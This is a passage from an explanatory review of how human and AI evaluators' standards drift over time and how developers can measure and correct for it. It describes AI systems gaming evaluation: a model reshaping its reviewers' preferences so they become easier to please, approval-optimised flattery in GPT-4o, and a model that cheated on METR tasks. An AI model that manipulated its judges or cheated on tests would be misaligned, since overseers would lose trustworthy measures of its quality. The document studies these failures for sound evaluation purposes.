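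The rise is smaller among the models that passed. It is 1.16 points a month for pairs in which both models had stable length, and 0.97 if both were also dated releases. These pairs also differ from the others in date and quality, so we can't attribute the gap between 0.97 and 1.71 to the hosts alone. Even if the hosts caused the whole gap, more than half of the rise would remain.

The last possible explanation considered here is a change to Arena's own page, since moving or enlarging a button can change how often people press it. The software's public history lists 56 changes to the voting page, eleven of them large. Rejections kept rising between redesigns, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely the researchers divided the period. If a redesign were responsible, rejections should have jumped on the day it went live and then stayed level. The jumps at the eleven large changes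 averaged 1.6 points in size, counting both rises and falls, the same as at 36 dates without a large change. The dates come from the software's records, and a change may have reached visitors a little later.

Together, these checks make a change in the voters the most likely explanation for a good part of the rise, but they don't identify what changed. Suppose a visitor in 2023 accepts an answer about fever in infants that leaves out the warning to see a doctor, then rejects the same answer in 2024. The visitor may have learned to notice the omission, which lowers $q$, or may have noticed it both times and stopped tolerating it, which means $r$ has risen. The visitor presses the same button either way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both changes as becoming "pickier" and say that the votes can't separate them.

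The suspected cause is equally hard to isolate. The researchers favour the explanation that people judge a model against the AI they have grown used to. But the average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data just as well. Arena's voters also chose to spend time comparing AI models, so they may not be typical users. The log ends in August 2024, when the best models were far weaker than today's, so it is unclear whether standards have kept rising since then.

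### One research idea, rated twice

Chatbot Arena can show slow shifts in a crowd's judgments, but hardly any of its voters judged the same pair of models twice at least a month apart, and those who did were reading different answers. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate exactly the same text twice. The researchers came from six departments, from biomedical engineering to sociology, and 21 were faculty members.

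Each participant read seven research ideas in each of two sessions, typically 23 days apart. Six ideas came from an AI system, and the seventh was a summary of a published paper close to the participant's own field but written by other people. All seven had the same format and appeared in random order. The AI ideas could change between sessions, but the seventh stayed the same, and participants did not know that an idea would come back. They scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated it on eight narrower criteria, including originality, clarity and how easy it would be to carry out.

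On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero or slightly negative. When the researchers repeated the analysis under seven rules for excluding extreme cases, the average change stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 and was statistically significant under only one rule, which removed three people. This result is too weak to establish that the group's standard moved in any direction, although the paper's title reports drift.

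The result is also too weak to rule out drift. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the average of 63 of them has a standard error of $2.2/\sqrt{63} \approx 0.28$. If the true average rise in researchers' scores over three weeks were 0.44 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 200 people.

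The evidence that individuals are inconsistent is much firmer. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which in outline is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance of lasting differences}}{\text{variance of lasting differences} + \text{variance of changes between sessions}}.$$

It equals 1 if everyone repeats their first score exactly, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. For overall quality it was 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. So about 41% of the variation in scores came from influences that didn't last three weeks. Excluding extreme cases raised the figure, but never above 0.74. For single criteria, agreement on a similar scale ranged from 0.28 for whether an idea was clearly written to 0.63 for whether it was socially and legally acceptable.

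Zhang, Wang and Chen also worked out how far one person's score has to move before the change means anything. The typical error in a single score was 1.585 points, and a change involves two scores, so the 95% threshold is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4 \text{ points}.$$

If a researcher scores an idea 8 one month and 4 the next on an eleven-point scale, the drop is too small to show a real change of view. If the ten reviewers of the health-question system were this inconsistent, their average score for a single unchanged answer could move by about 1.4 points through noise alone.

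Noise of this size makes it harder to improve an AI system from ratings. After the first session, the researchers adjusted their AI system to match the participants' scores and used it to choose new ideas for the second. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44. After allowing for that rise, the researchers could detect no gain. Because the 0.44 rise is itself uncertain, these ratings can't show whether the adjustment worked.

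### Did the researchers' priorities change?

A person can start giving higher scores without changing how much each criterion matters to them. To look for a change in priorities, Zhang, Wang and Chen used the ratings of all the ideas to estimate how strongly each of the eight criteria influenced the overall score, then checked whether any of these weights differed between sessions. Applicability and clarity had the most influence, while whether an idea stayed within established ways of thinking had almost none.

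None of the eight weights changed significantly. The smallest p-value was 0.071 after correction for eight tests, so the study could have missed a modest shift in one criterion. Three weeks is also a short time for scientists to change their view of what makes a good idea. The result is consistent with judges keeping the same priorities while their scores change, but a longer study might find that their priorities change too.

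The researchers looked for a cause of the wandering but didn't find one. The length of the gap, the time of day, the idea's place in the questionnaire, the quality of the ideas before it and the participant's seniority all failed to predict the scores. Familiarity with the questionnaire might also have contributed. When a separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, their scores rose by an average of 0.13 points, with a margin of error from −0.24 to 0.51. This range is consistent both with familiarity having no effect and with it causing the entire rise of 0.44.

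### Examination markers

Examination boards have worried about shifting standards for much longer than AI developers, because an essay should get the same grade whether it is marked on Monday or Friday. If a marker's average mark falls during the week, the marker may have become stricter or the later essays may be worse, an ambiguity that Arena and the Duke study avoided.

The statistical models they use give severity a term of its own. In a many-facet Rasch model, the odds that a marker gives an essay $k$ points rather than $k-1$ are

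$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \lambda_t - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the essay, $\lambda_t$ is the marker's severity at time $t$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of earning that particular point. If $\lambda_t$ goes up by 1, the odds of the higher mark fall by a factor of about 2.7. A marker can also change in other ways. The scores may follow quality less closely, which is a loss of accuracy, or the marker may start to use the scale differently, for instance by retreating to the middle marks. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied that retreat, known as central tendency, together with drift in severity.

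Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied a model of this kind to the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Some markers' accuracy changed significantly during marking, and others changed how they used the scale. A single correction for strictness would therefore not have fixed all the scores, even within one marking period.

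*Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier project on the same examination, in which each essay normally has only one marker. To compare markers who otherwise had no essays in common, the researchers had a panel of highly experienced markers choose benchmark essays and agree on a score for each. Many other markers then scored copies of these benchmarks during the live marking. The researchers also recorded when each marker started and finished every packet, so that they could tell when a change occurred.

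*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of markers on the writing paper of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014, using one measure of severity and two of consistency. Individual markers' severity and consistency weren't stable, so predicting them from one year to the next was difficult, though not impossible. Past records also became less useful as markers joined and left the group.

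Whether such changes matter depends on what the scores are used for. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that marking in one large programme was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short answers in English. Essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is paid to score examinations, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel when a final score combines them.

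Even when scoring standards change little on average, the changes can matter to individual pupils. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* compared consecutive years of a statewide test, with samples of about 1,200 and 2,000 pupils. Markers rescored the first year's papers so that changes in marking could be separated from differences between the pupils. The markers weren't consistently stricter or more lenient across ages and subjects, but in writing, adjusting for their differences changed how many pupils counted as proficient. The writing test had a single essay, scored from 0 to 5, and one point can decide the result for a pupil near a pass mark.

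### Direction, size and kind of verdict

Arena's voters became harsher, Duke's researchers may have become slightly more generous, and examination markers moved in both directions. These findings are compatible because the circumstances were so different. Arena's voters had no instructions about what "bad" meant and were voting during rapid progress in AI. Duke's researchers had a written description for every level of the eight narrower criteria, though not for the overall score. Their sessions were also close together. At Arena's average pace, rejections would rise by only about 1.3 percentage points in 23 days, which a study of 63 people could hardly detect.

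| | Chatbot Arena | Duke researchers | Examination markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stayed the same | The two models | The text of one idea | Benchmark or re-marked papers in some studies |
| Period | 15 months | Typically 23 days | One marking period to 12 years |
| Average movement | Harsher | Slightly milder, possibly by chance | Mixed |
| Individual judges | Harsher within the same network address | Moderately consistent | Often unstable |
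| Comparative verdicts | No trend in 2024 | Not collected | Not part of these findings |

Participants in the Duke study never had to say which of two ideas was better, so their preferences may have been as changeable as their scores. The evidence that comparative verdicts are steadier than absolute ones therefore comes only from Arena, and mainly from eight months of 2024. It is good evidence for those months, because the same people gave both kinds of verdict on the same pairs of models, using the same buttons.

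A developer can't correct another panel's results by adding back Arena's 1.71 points a month. The reviewers of the health-question system work from medical criteria, and they might drift more slowly than Arena's public, or become more lenient. But a drift of similar size would be enough to mislead their developers. Suppose the developers withdraw any version if the panel accepts fewer than 80% of its answers, and the current version starts the year at 85%. If the panel becomes harsher by 1.5 points a month, the figure will be 76% by July, and the developers will withdraw a version that is as good as it was in January.

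## Why do standards move, and when is the change an improvement?

A panel may become harsher by 1.5 points a month because its reviewers have learned something. For example, they may have noticed that answers about fever ignore the baby's age, which is a good reason to reject answers they used to accept. But they may also have grown used to better answers, or be tired. The scores could look the same in all three cases, but the developers should keep the first change and correct for the other two.

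### Getting used to better answers

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge things against an "adaptation level", a reference that pools what they have experienced before. Better experiences raise the reference, so the same thing then seems worse. In a simple version of this idea, each answer of quality $q_n$ pulls a reviewer's reference $r_n$ a small fraction $a$ of the way towards it:

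$$r_{n+1} = r_n + a\,(q_n - r_n).$$

Suppose the reference starts at 5, the system's new answers are all worth 8, and $a$ is 0.01. The first answer raises the reference by 0.03. After 100 answers, the reference is $8 - 3 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 6.9$, so an old answer worth 6 is now below it.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory makes a similar prediction for a different reason. It holds that an item's rating depends on where the item lies between the worst and best items the judge has seen, and on the share of those items it beats. Suppose an answer worth 6 appears in January among answers worth 2 to 8 and beats 70% of them. It is 67% of the way up the range, so if position and share count equally, its rating is about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. By June the answers run from 4 to 10, and the same answer is 33% of the way up and beats only 20%, so its rating drops to about 0.27. Both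 theories imply that a system can lower the ratings of its mediocre answers just by no longer producing its worst ones.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu favour adaptation as the explanation for the harsher verdicts on Chatbot Arena, but their data can't separate it from other influences that grew over the same months. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, which is consistent with either slow adaptation or none. They suggest giving people stronger or weaker AI for matched tasks, then having them all rate the same saved answers, which could settle the question. Until someone does this, adaptation is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of drift among AI evaluators.

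### When bad answers become rare

A self-improving system also changes how often its reviewers see a serious fault. In the classic experiment on how such changes affect judgement, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*) showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. That share stayed at 50% for one group and fell in steps for the other, reaching 6% from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, the second group was calling in-between dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

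Warning people that blue dots would become less common didn't prevent the shift. Neither did telling them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent participants, although the payment may have helped a little. The coefficient for the difference from the stable group was 15.3 for people who had both the instruction and the payment offer, 22.0 for people who had neither, and 27.8 for people who had only the instruction, so asking for consistency didn't help by itself. When blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed instead.

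The effect also appeared in moral judgement. Participants acting as an ethics committee reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies. After the first 96, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some participants, who then began rejecting ambiguous proposals they would have allowed earlier. If the health panel behaved the same way, its reviewers would start calling clumsy answers unsafe as dangerous ones disappeared. The share they marked unsafe might stay level while the system became much safer.

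Reviewers' standards could also move the other way, depending on whether anyone tells them when they are wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback after each answer, while reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The 51 participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had no feedback, but called fewer dots blue when they had it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "no" more often and may compensate by saying "yes", while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "yes".

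That caution can be reasonable. Suppose a vague phrase is four times as likely to appear in an unsafe answer as in a safe one. If half of all answers are unsafe, an answer with the phrase has an 80% chance of being unsafe. If only a tenth are unsafe, its chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 4}{0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 31\%.$$

A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should flag the answer in the first case and pass it in the second. But a reviewer who thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm might sensibly flag it in both.

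Professional training doesn't remove these effects. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal white blood cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. When abnormal cells became rarer and participants received feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, there was little or no shift in either direction. They also note that the widening Levari and colleagues found is robust for concepts with no clear reference standard, such as blue, but less consistent for tasks with a clearer one, such as matching photographs of faces. Reviewers might therefore keep the same standard for whether a drug dose is wrong while their idea of an "overconfident" answer expands.

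The size of the change matters too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments covering 62 outcomes, found that larger differences in target frequency went with larger shifts in people's willingness to report a target. A loop that removes most of its serious errors within a few rounds would therefore tend to shift its reviewers' standards more than one that improves slowly. These conclusions are extrapolated from experiments with dots, faces, proposals and medical images, none of which asked people to judge AI output.

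### Criteria discovered while grading

People who judge AI output often find out what they want by reading it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who had built products with language models. Most worked on a task in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. They graded a sample of the outputs "good" or "bad" so that the tool could choose the checks that best matched their grades.

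Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept a hashtag while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether the second was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this phenomenon criteria drift.

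Adding a criterion and loosening one have different consequences in a self-improvement loop. A reviewer who adds a rule about infants after reading a dangerous answer has learned from the system's failure. But if the reviewer relaxes "every claim needs a source" to "most claims need a source" because the system rarely supplies them all, the standard has been set by the system's performance, and the next version can pass without improving.

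Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with previous grades, despite not thinking it was bad. A record of grades can therefore look stable even after the grader's opinion has changed.

The study is direct evidence about evaluators of AI, but it was small, and its sessions of about an hour can't show whether criteria would settle after a week of grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because participants were fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep arriving. The study also had no independent measure of whether the revised criteria were better.

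*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people set before seeing outputs from those they set afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each read a request to an AI system, wrote criteria for a good reply, read three replies and then revised the criteria. Experts put much of their knowledge into their initial criteria. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian specified added sugar below 20% of the recommended daily limit and fibre of at least 10% of the daily value. Lay users cared more about clear layout and plain language.

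After reading the replies, the experts added criteria when they noticed errors, and the lay users did so when they noticed gaps. But the groups' criteria also became more similar, because everyone was drawing on features of the replies. For the health system, this is a reason to ask doctors, before they read any answers, what an answer about infant fever must include. They may still notice a missing warning afterwards, but a fluent reply about paracetamol and fluids will draw their attention to those topics.

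### Practice, tiredness and lost skill

Practice and fatigue can change a reviewer's standard even if the answers stay the same. On Arena, experienced voters rejected more answers than newer ones did, which may reflect practice or may mean that demanding people vote more. There is less evidence about fatigue. Developers report feeling drained by reviewing AI-written code, and EvalGen has an "I'm Tired" button for people who want to stop grading, but neither fact shows whether tired reviewers become stricter or more lenient.

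In the dot experiment, the group for which blue dots stayed equally common judged 1,000 dots, with a chance to rest after every 50. It applied nearly the same standard at the end as at the beginning, so repetition alone evidently doesn't have to shift a simple judgement. But checking a long medical answer is far harder than naming a colour, and a tired reviewer can save effort by skipping the hardest claims.

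Reviewers may also lose skills that they hand over to AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

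Critics objected that the study was observational. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to use the AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The drop is worrying, but the study can't establish that reliance on AI caused it. It is more speculative still to expect a similar loss among people who evaluate AI. If it did happen, a panel that normally worked with an automated fact checker would miss more errors whenever it worked without one, and its verdicts would look more lenient.

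### Picking up an AI's bias

Reviewers who see an AI's verdict before giving their own may gradually adopt its standard. In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. An AI trained on their judgements exaggerated this bias, and new participants who interacted with the AI became more biased themselves. AI amplified people's biases significantly more than other people did, and participants often didn't realise how much it had influenced them.

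According to The Debrief, participants were also less easily influenced when the researchers told them that another person had made the decisions. Glickman said that interacting with accurate AI can improve people's judgement. The effect of showing the health panel's reviewers an automated score would therefore depend on how accurate the score was. An automated judge trained on the panel's past verdicts could amplify the panel's mistakes and pass them back to the reviewers.

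These experiments are closer to AI evaluation than the dot experiments, because the influence came from an AI. But the participants were judging things like faces, not the quality of the AI's work.

### When a system changes its own judge

In a self-improvement loop, the system under review can change the reviewers' standards. This makes "satisfy the reviewers" ambiguous, because it could refer to the standards they hold now or the ones they will hold after using the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending the usual mathematical model of an AI agent pursuing a reward. In their version, the reward depends on a person's current preferences, and the agent's actions can change those preferences.

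Suppose version A of the health system writes careful answers, and version B writes brisk ones that leave out caveats. Reviewers first score A at 7 and B at 5. Working with A doesn't change how they score, but after three months with B they have come to like its manner, and they score B at 8 and A at 4.

| What "satisfy the reviewers" means | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by the standard they hold at the start | 7 | 5 | A |
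| Score by the standard each version leaves them with | 7 | 8 | B |
| Total of monthly scores over 6 months | 42 | 39 | A |
| Total of monthly scores over 24 months | 168 | 183 | B |

Every row describes the same reviewers and the same two versions. Judging by the starting standard prevents B from winning by changing people's taste, but it also ignores anything the reviewers legitimately learned. Developers could instead switch versions only when the old and new standards agree. Here they disagree, so the developers would keep the version they already had, even if the new standard was an improvement. They could also use the standard the reviewers would have developed without the system, but nobody can observe that directly. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for systems that can influence preferences and found that each one either risked encouraging undesirable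 influence or was too cautious.

A loop that collects a quick verdict before each release would probably reject version B, because reviewers who haven't used it score it at 5. B has a better chance if the verdict comes from people who have used it for months, or if developers train the system to maximise approval over a long period. B could also arrive in small steps, with each version dropping one caveat and reviewers getting used to the loss before the next. In each case, selection would favour versions that happened to make their judges easier to please, even if the system had no plan to manipulate people.

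The evidence for the whole cycle is incomplete. Glickman and Sharot showed that a biased AI can shift people's judgements, and the GPT-4o episode showed that optimising for users' approval can produce flattery. To demonstrate the cycle, a study would have to show that, over several rounds, the system shifts reviewers' standards and then improves only by those shifted standards.

### Keep the standard or change it?

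Developers who want to compare versions have a strong reason to hold the standard fixed. Suppose that in January 80% of the health system's answers pass, and in June the panel adds a rule that answers about infants must say when to seek urgent care. The June version passes 79% of the time. It looks no better, but reviewers can apply both standards to both versions:

| | January version | June version |
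|---|---|---|
| Passes the January standard | 80% | 88% |
| Passes the June standard | 62% | 79% |

The system has improved by 8 points on the old standard and 17 on the new one. Comparing 80% with 79% mixes the two standards and hides both gains.

Standards can also become more lenient. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a study of an online labour market in which average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. They warn that the meaning of a label such as "acceptable" depends on when it was given, so training a model on labels from several years may teach it several standards at once.

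But a fixed standard preserves its original mistakes. If the January panel didn't know that fever is more dangerous in the youngest babies, holding its standard constant would keep rewarding answers that leave this out for as long as the loop ran. Medical advice and users' needs also change. Levari and colleagues use two examples to show that a standard should shift in some cases and not in others. A shopper should count more bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a radiologist shouldn't count more things as tumours because tumours have become rare. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting a fixed measure alongside a current one, since people's needs may have genuinely risen.

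One way to update a standard without losing the old one is to keep the cases that shaped it. In Lee and Kahng (2026), *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, people revising an AI system's instructions marked each failure they found and wrote down why it was wrong. Each example then became part of a test set, which they used to check every later revision. In a trial with 16 people, this method led to more detailed instructions and larger test sets than a baseline method, and the models' behaviour matched the participants' intentions better. The trial didn't test whether those intentions were good, but later reviewers can examine each saved case and dispute the reason recorded with it.

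The choice of criterion can greatly change a result even if nobody's judgement drifts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Counting a cheated task as a failure necessarily gives a lower figure than counting it as a success.

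The largest figure is more than 23 times the smallest for the same model, though METR did not consider the figures robust. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with unsupervised work has good reason to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about its ability to get past safeguards might count a successful cheat as a sign of that ability. If METR had used one rule for this model and the other for its successor, the change of rule could have affected the results more than any difference between the two models.

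### Three tests of a new standard

If the health panel has begun rejecting fever answers that don't ask about the baby's age, developers could first mix some of January's answers in with new ones, hide the dates, and see whether reviewers reject the old answers for the same omission. Reviewers who pass the old answers but fail equivalent new ones aren't applying the rule they claim to have adopted. They shouldn't see their earlier grades, because a wish to be consistent can distort the result, as it did for the EvalGen participant who graded against personal opinion. Passing this test doesn't make a standard better, though. A reviewer who now thinks every blunt sentence is unsafe could apply that view consistently to old and new answers.

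Outcomes provide a stronger test. Suppose developers follow up 200 fever answers and find that 40 of them led parents to wait too long before seeking care. January's standard would have flagged 10 of those 40 and 8 of the other 160, while June's would flag 30 and 16. Catching 20 more harmful answers is clearly worth 8 more false alarms. A panel that had merely become stricter might flag 20 of the 40 and 80 of the 160. It would catch more harmful answers than in January, but an answer it flagged would be no more likely to be harmful than one it passed.

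Such data are hard to get because serious outcomes are rare, parents may not report them, and weeks can pass before anyone knows what happened. Someone also has to choose which outcomes count. An answer can be false without harming anyone, so a standard that predicts delayed care well may still be a poor standard of truthfulness.

The third test asks whether the system caused the change. Developers could compare the panel with equally qualified reviewers who haven't used the system. If only the panel has stopped minding missing caveats, the system's own answers are a likely cause, and the developers shouldn't count the higher scores as progress without independent evidence. The tests can give different answers for different changes:

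| Change in the panel's standard | Applied to old answers too? | Predicts harm better? | Caused by the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an urgent-care warning after reading new medical guidance | Yes | Probably | No |
| Calls clumsy wording unsafe now that dangerous advice is rare | Perhaps | Unlikely | Yes, by improving |
| Stops minding missing caveats after months of confident answers | Yes | No | Yes |
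| Checks the baby's age after a well-sourced answer explained why it matters | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The last two changes both came from the system, but only one makes the panel worse. Rejecting every standard the system influenced would discard useful changes along with harmful ones. Developers could reasonably adopt the rule about the baby's age once doctors who have never used the system confirm it against the medical evidence.

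## How can a change in the judge be told apart from a change in the system?

Developers have to notice that a standard has changed before they can ask whether the new one is better. If the panel judging the health-question system grows stricter between January and June, the system can improve and still get the same score, so developers need extra judgements of something that hasn't changed.

### Four scores instead of two

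Gong and colleagues recommend two comparisons. Scoring the same saved version of a system with different versions of the evaluator reveals evaluator drift, and scoring successive versions of the system with one fixed evaluator reveals change in the system. Together they fill a two-by-two table, here with invented averages for the health system:

| | January panel | June panel |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 7.0 | 6.2 |
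| June version | 7.9 | 7.0 |

The developers originally had only the 7.0 in the top left and the 7.0 in the bottom right. The top row shows that the June panel scores the January version 0.8 points lower than the January panel did, so the panel has become stricter. The right-hand column shows that the June panel prefers the June version by 0.8 points, so the system has improved. If $S_0$ and $J_0$ are January's version and panel, and $S_1$ and $J_1$ are June's, the change the developers saw is

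$$J_1(S_1) - J_0(S_0) = \underbrace{[J_1(S_1) - J_1(S_0)]}_{\text{system: } +0.8} + \underbrace{[J_1(S_0) - J_0(S_0)]}_{\text{panel: } -0.8} = 0.$$

Going through the bottom-left cell instead gives +0.9 for the system and −0.9 for the panel. The estimates differ by 0.1 because the panel became slightly harsher on the new version than on the old one. A difference this small could be noise, but a large one would suggest that the panel's priorities had changed, for instance that it now dislikes brevity and the new version is brief. The size of the system's improvement would then depend on whether it was measured by the panel's old standard or its new one, and the developers would have to say which they were using.

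Both versions also need to answer the same questions. If parents asked harder questions in June, the scores could fall without any change in the system or the panel.

### When the old panel is gone

Developers can save an automated judge and run it again later if they control the model, but they can't return ten human reviewers to the state they were in last January. They can therefore never observe the 7.9 in the table. The formula above doesn't need that number, only January's recorded score and the June panel's scores for both versions, so developers just have to save January's answers and mix them in with the new ones the June panel scores.

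Rescoring 100 old answers is enough to detect a large drift. If single scores have a standard deviation of one point, the change in one answer's score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the average change over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.14. A drop of 0.8 in the average would stand out clearly. At ten minutes an answer, rereading all 100 takes about 17 hours.

The missing cell, the January panel's verdict on the June version, matters if the developers suspect the panel has got worse, perhaps by growing used to answers without caveats. To estimate that verdict, they could ask new reviewers to work from January's written criteria and graded examples, or train a model on January's verdicts. But written criteria leave out much of what the panel knew, and a model would copy the panel's mistakes and might misjudge kinds of answers that didn't exist in January.

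### Correcting with a repeated item

A smaller set of unchanged items can also provide a correction. In the Duke study, the AI ideas gained 0.29 points between sessions and the unchanged idea gained 0.44, so the corrected gain is

$$0.29 - 0.44 = -0.15.$$

Zhang, Wang and Chen did this subtraction separately for each participant and got an average of −0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454. The apparent gain disappeared, though the interval includes a real gain of almost half a point.

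The system picked six AI ideas from the same pool of 100 in each session, and on average 2.78 of them appeared in both, which made a gain harder to see. Among ideas that appeared in only one session, the raw gain was larger, at 0.57 points, but the correction reduced it to 0.12, which chance could easily explain.

The subtraction is fair only if people's scores for the unchanged idea drift as much as their scores for the others. Familiarity could break this assumption, because participants had seen the unchanged idea before, while most of the AI ideas in the second session were new to them. If recognising an idea makes it seem better, the correction removes too much. The unchanged idea also scored well above the AI ideas, which would matter if scores for strong and weak ideas drifted differently, but the researchers found no sign of this.

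One repeated idea per person is also a very small control. The average change for that idea has a standard error of about 0.28, compared with about 0.31 for the corrected result, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from the control. Four repeated ideas per person would halve the control's standard error if their errors were independent. Zhang, Wang and Chen decided against repeating more ideas because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

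### Correcting with frozen models

A frozen reference is an unchanged system that developers keep in the evaluation so that they can compare later verdicts with earlier ones. Chatbot Arena had many. Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined each of the 18 fixed models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone tracking these models individually would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse, even though the models had not changed.

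To correct a model's record, the researchers estimated how verdicts shifted each month on all the pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of model A's pairs in January and 22% in May. If rejections on the other pairs rose by 6 points, only 1 point of A's 7-point increase is due to A itself. The estimate has to exclude A's pairs, because otherwise the correction would subtract part of A's own decline.

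After the correction, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall. A developer should check those four first for a change in how the host runs the model.

The method removes the effect of anything that affects all the models equally, whether that is stricter voters, harder questions or a redesigned voting page. It therefore can't show that the voters caused the shared rise, but a developer asking whether one model has declined doesn't need to know the cause. The method would mislead if the reference models had changed, for example because one host had shortened all their answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest saved pairs of questions and answers as a stricter reference, since a frozen model still has to answer new questions. The health system's developers could use both by having the January version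 answer a few of each week's questions and having the panel rescore a saved file of old answers.

### A running bet on the judge

These corrections use months of past scores, but developers who release a version every week need a warning soon after the judge changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) introduces such a warning for LLM judges, large language models that score the output of other AI systems. These judges can change without notice when a vendor updates the model or someone edits its instructions.

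The method relies on anchor items, which have fixed reference labels and go back to the judge at intervals. Before monitoring begins, the developers set aside a collection of items that people have scored. From then on, the current judge regularly rescores one of them, picked at random. If its score is $y$ and the human score is $h$, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}.$$

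The gap is 0.5 when the judge agrees with the human score and 0.4 when the judge scores 0.2 lower (two points on the health panel's ten-point scale). The developers also record $g_0$, the average gap at the start. Changes in the product can't shift the gap, because the anchors are old items that the product no longer affects.

The monitor then makes an imaginary bet that the judge has become harsher. It starts with 1 unit of money, and each anchor check multiplies the money by

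$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake, chosen before the check. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages $g_0$ and the bet is fair. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville says that in a fair game of this kind, which starts at 1 and can never go below zero, the chance of ever reaching a level $L$ is at most $1/L$. A second bet, that the judge has become more lenient, runs alongside the first. For a judge with one scoring criterion, an alarm level of 40 gives each bet at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, or 5% together. That limit holds however long the monitor runs and however often the developers look at it.

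Suppose the baseline gap is 0.5, the gap is now 0.4 and the stake is 1. Each check multiplies the money by 1.1, and since

$$1.1^{38} \approx 37.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.1^{39} \approx 41.1,$$

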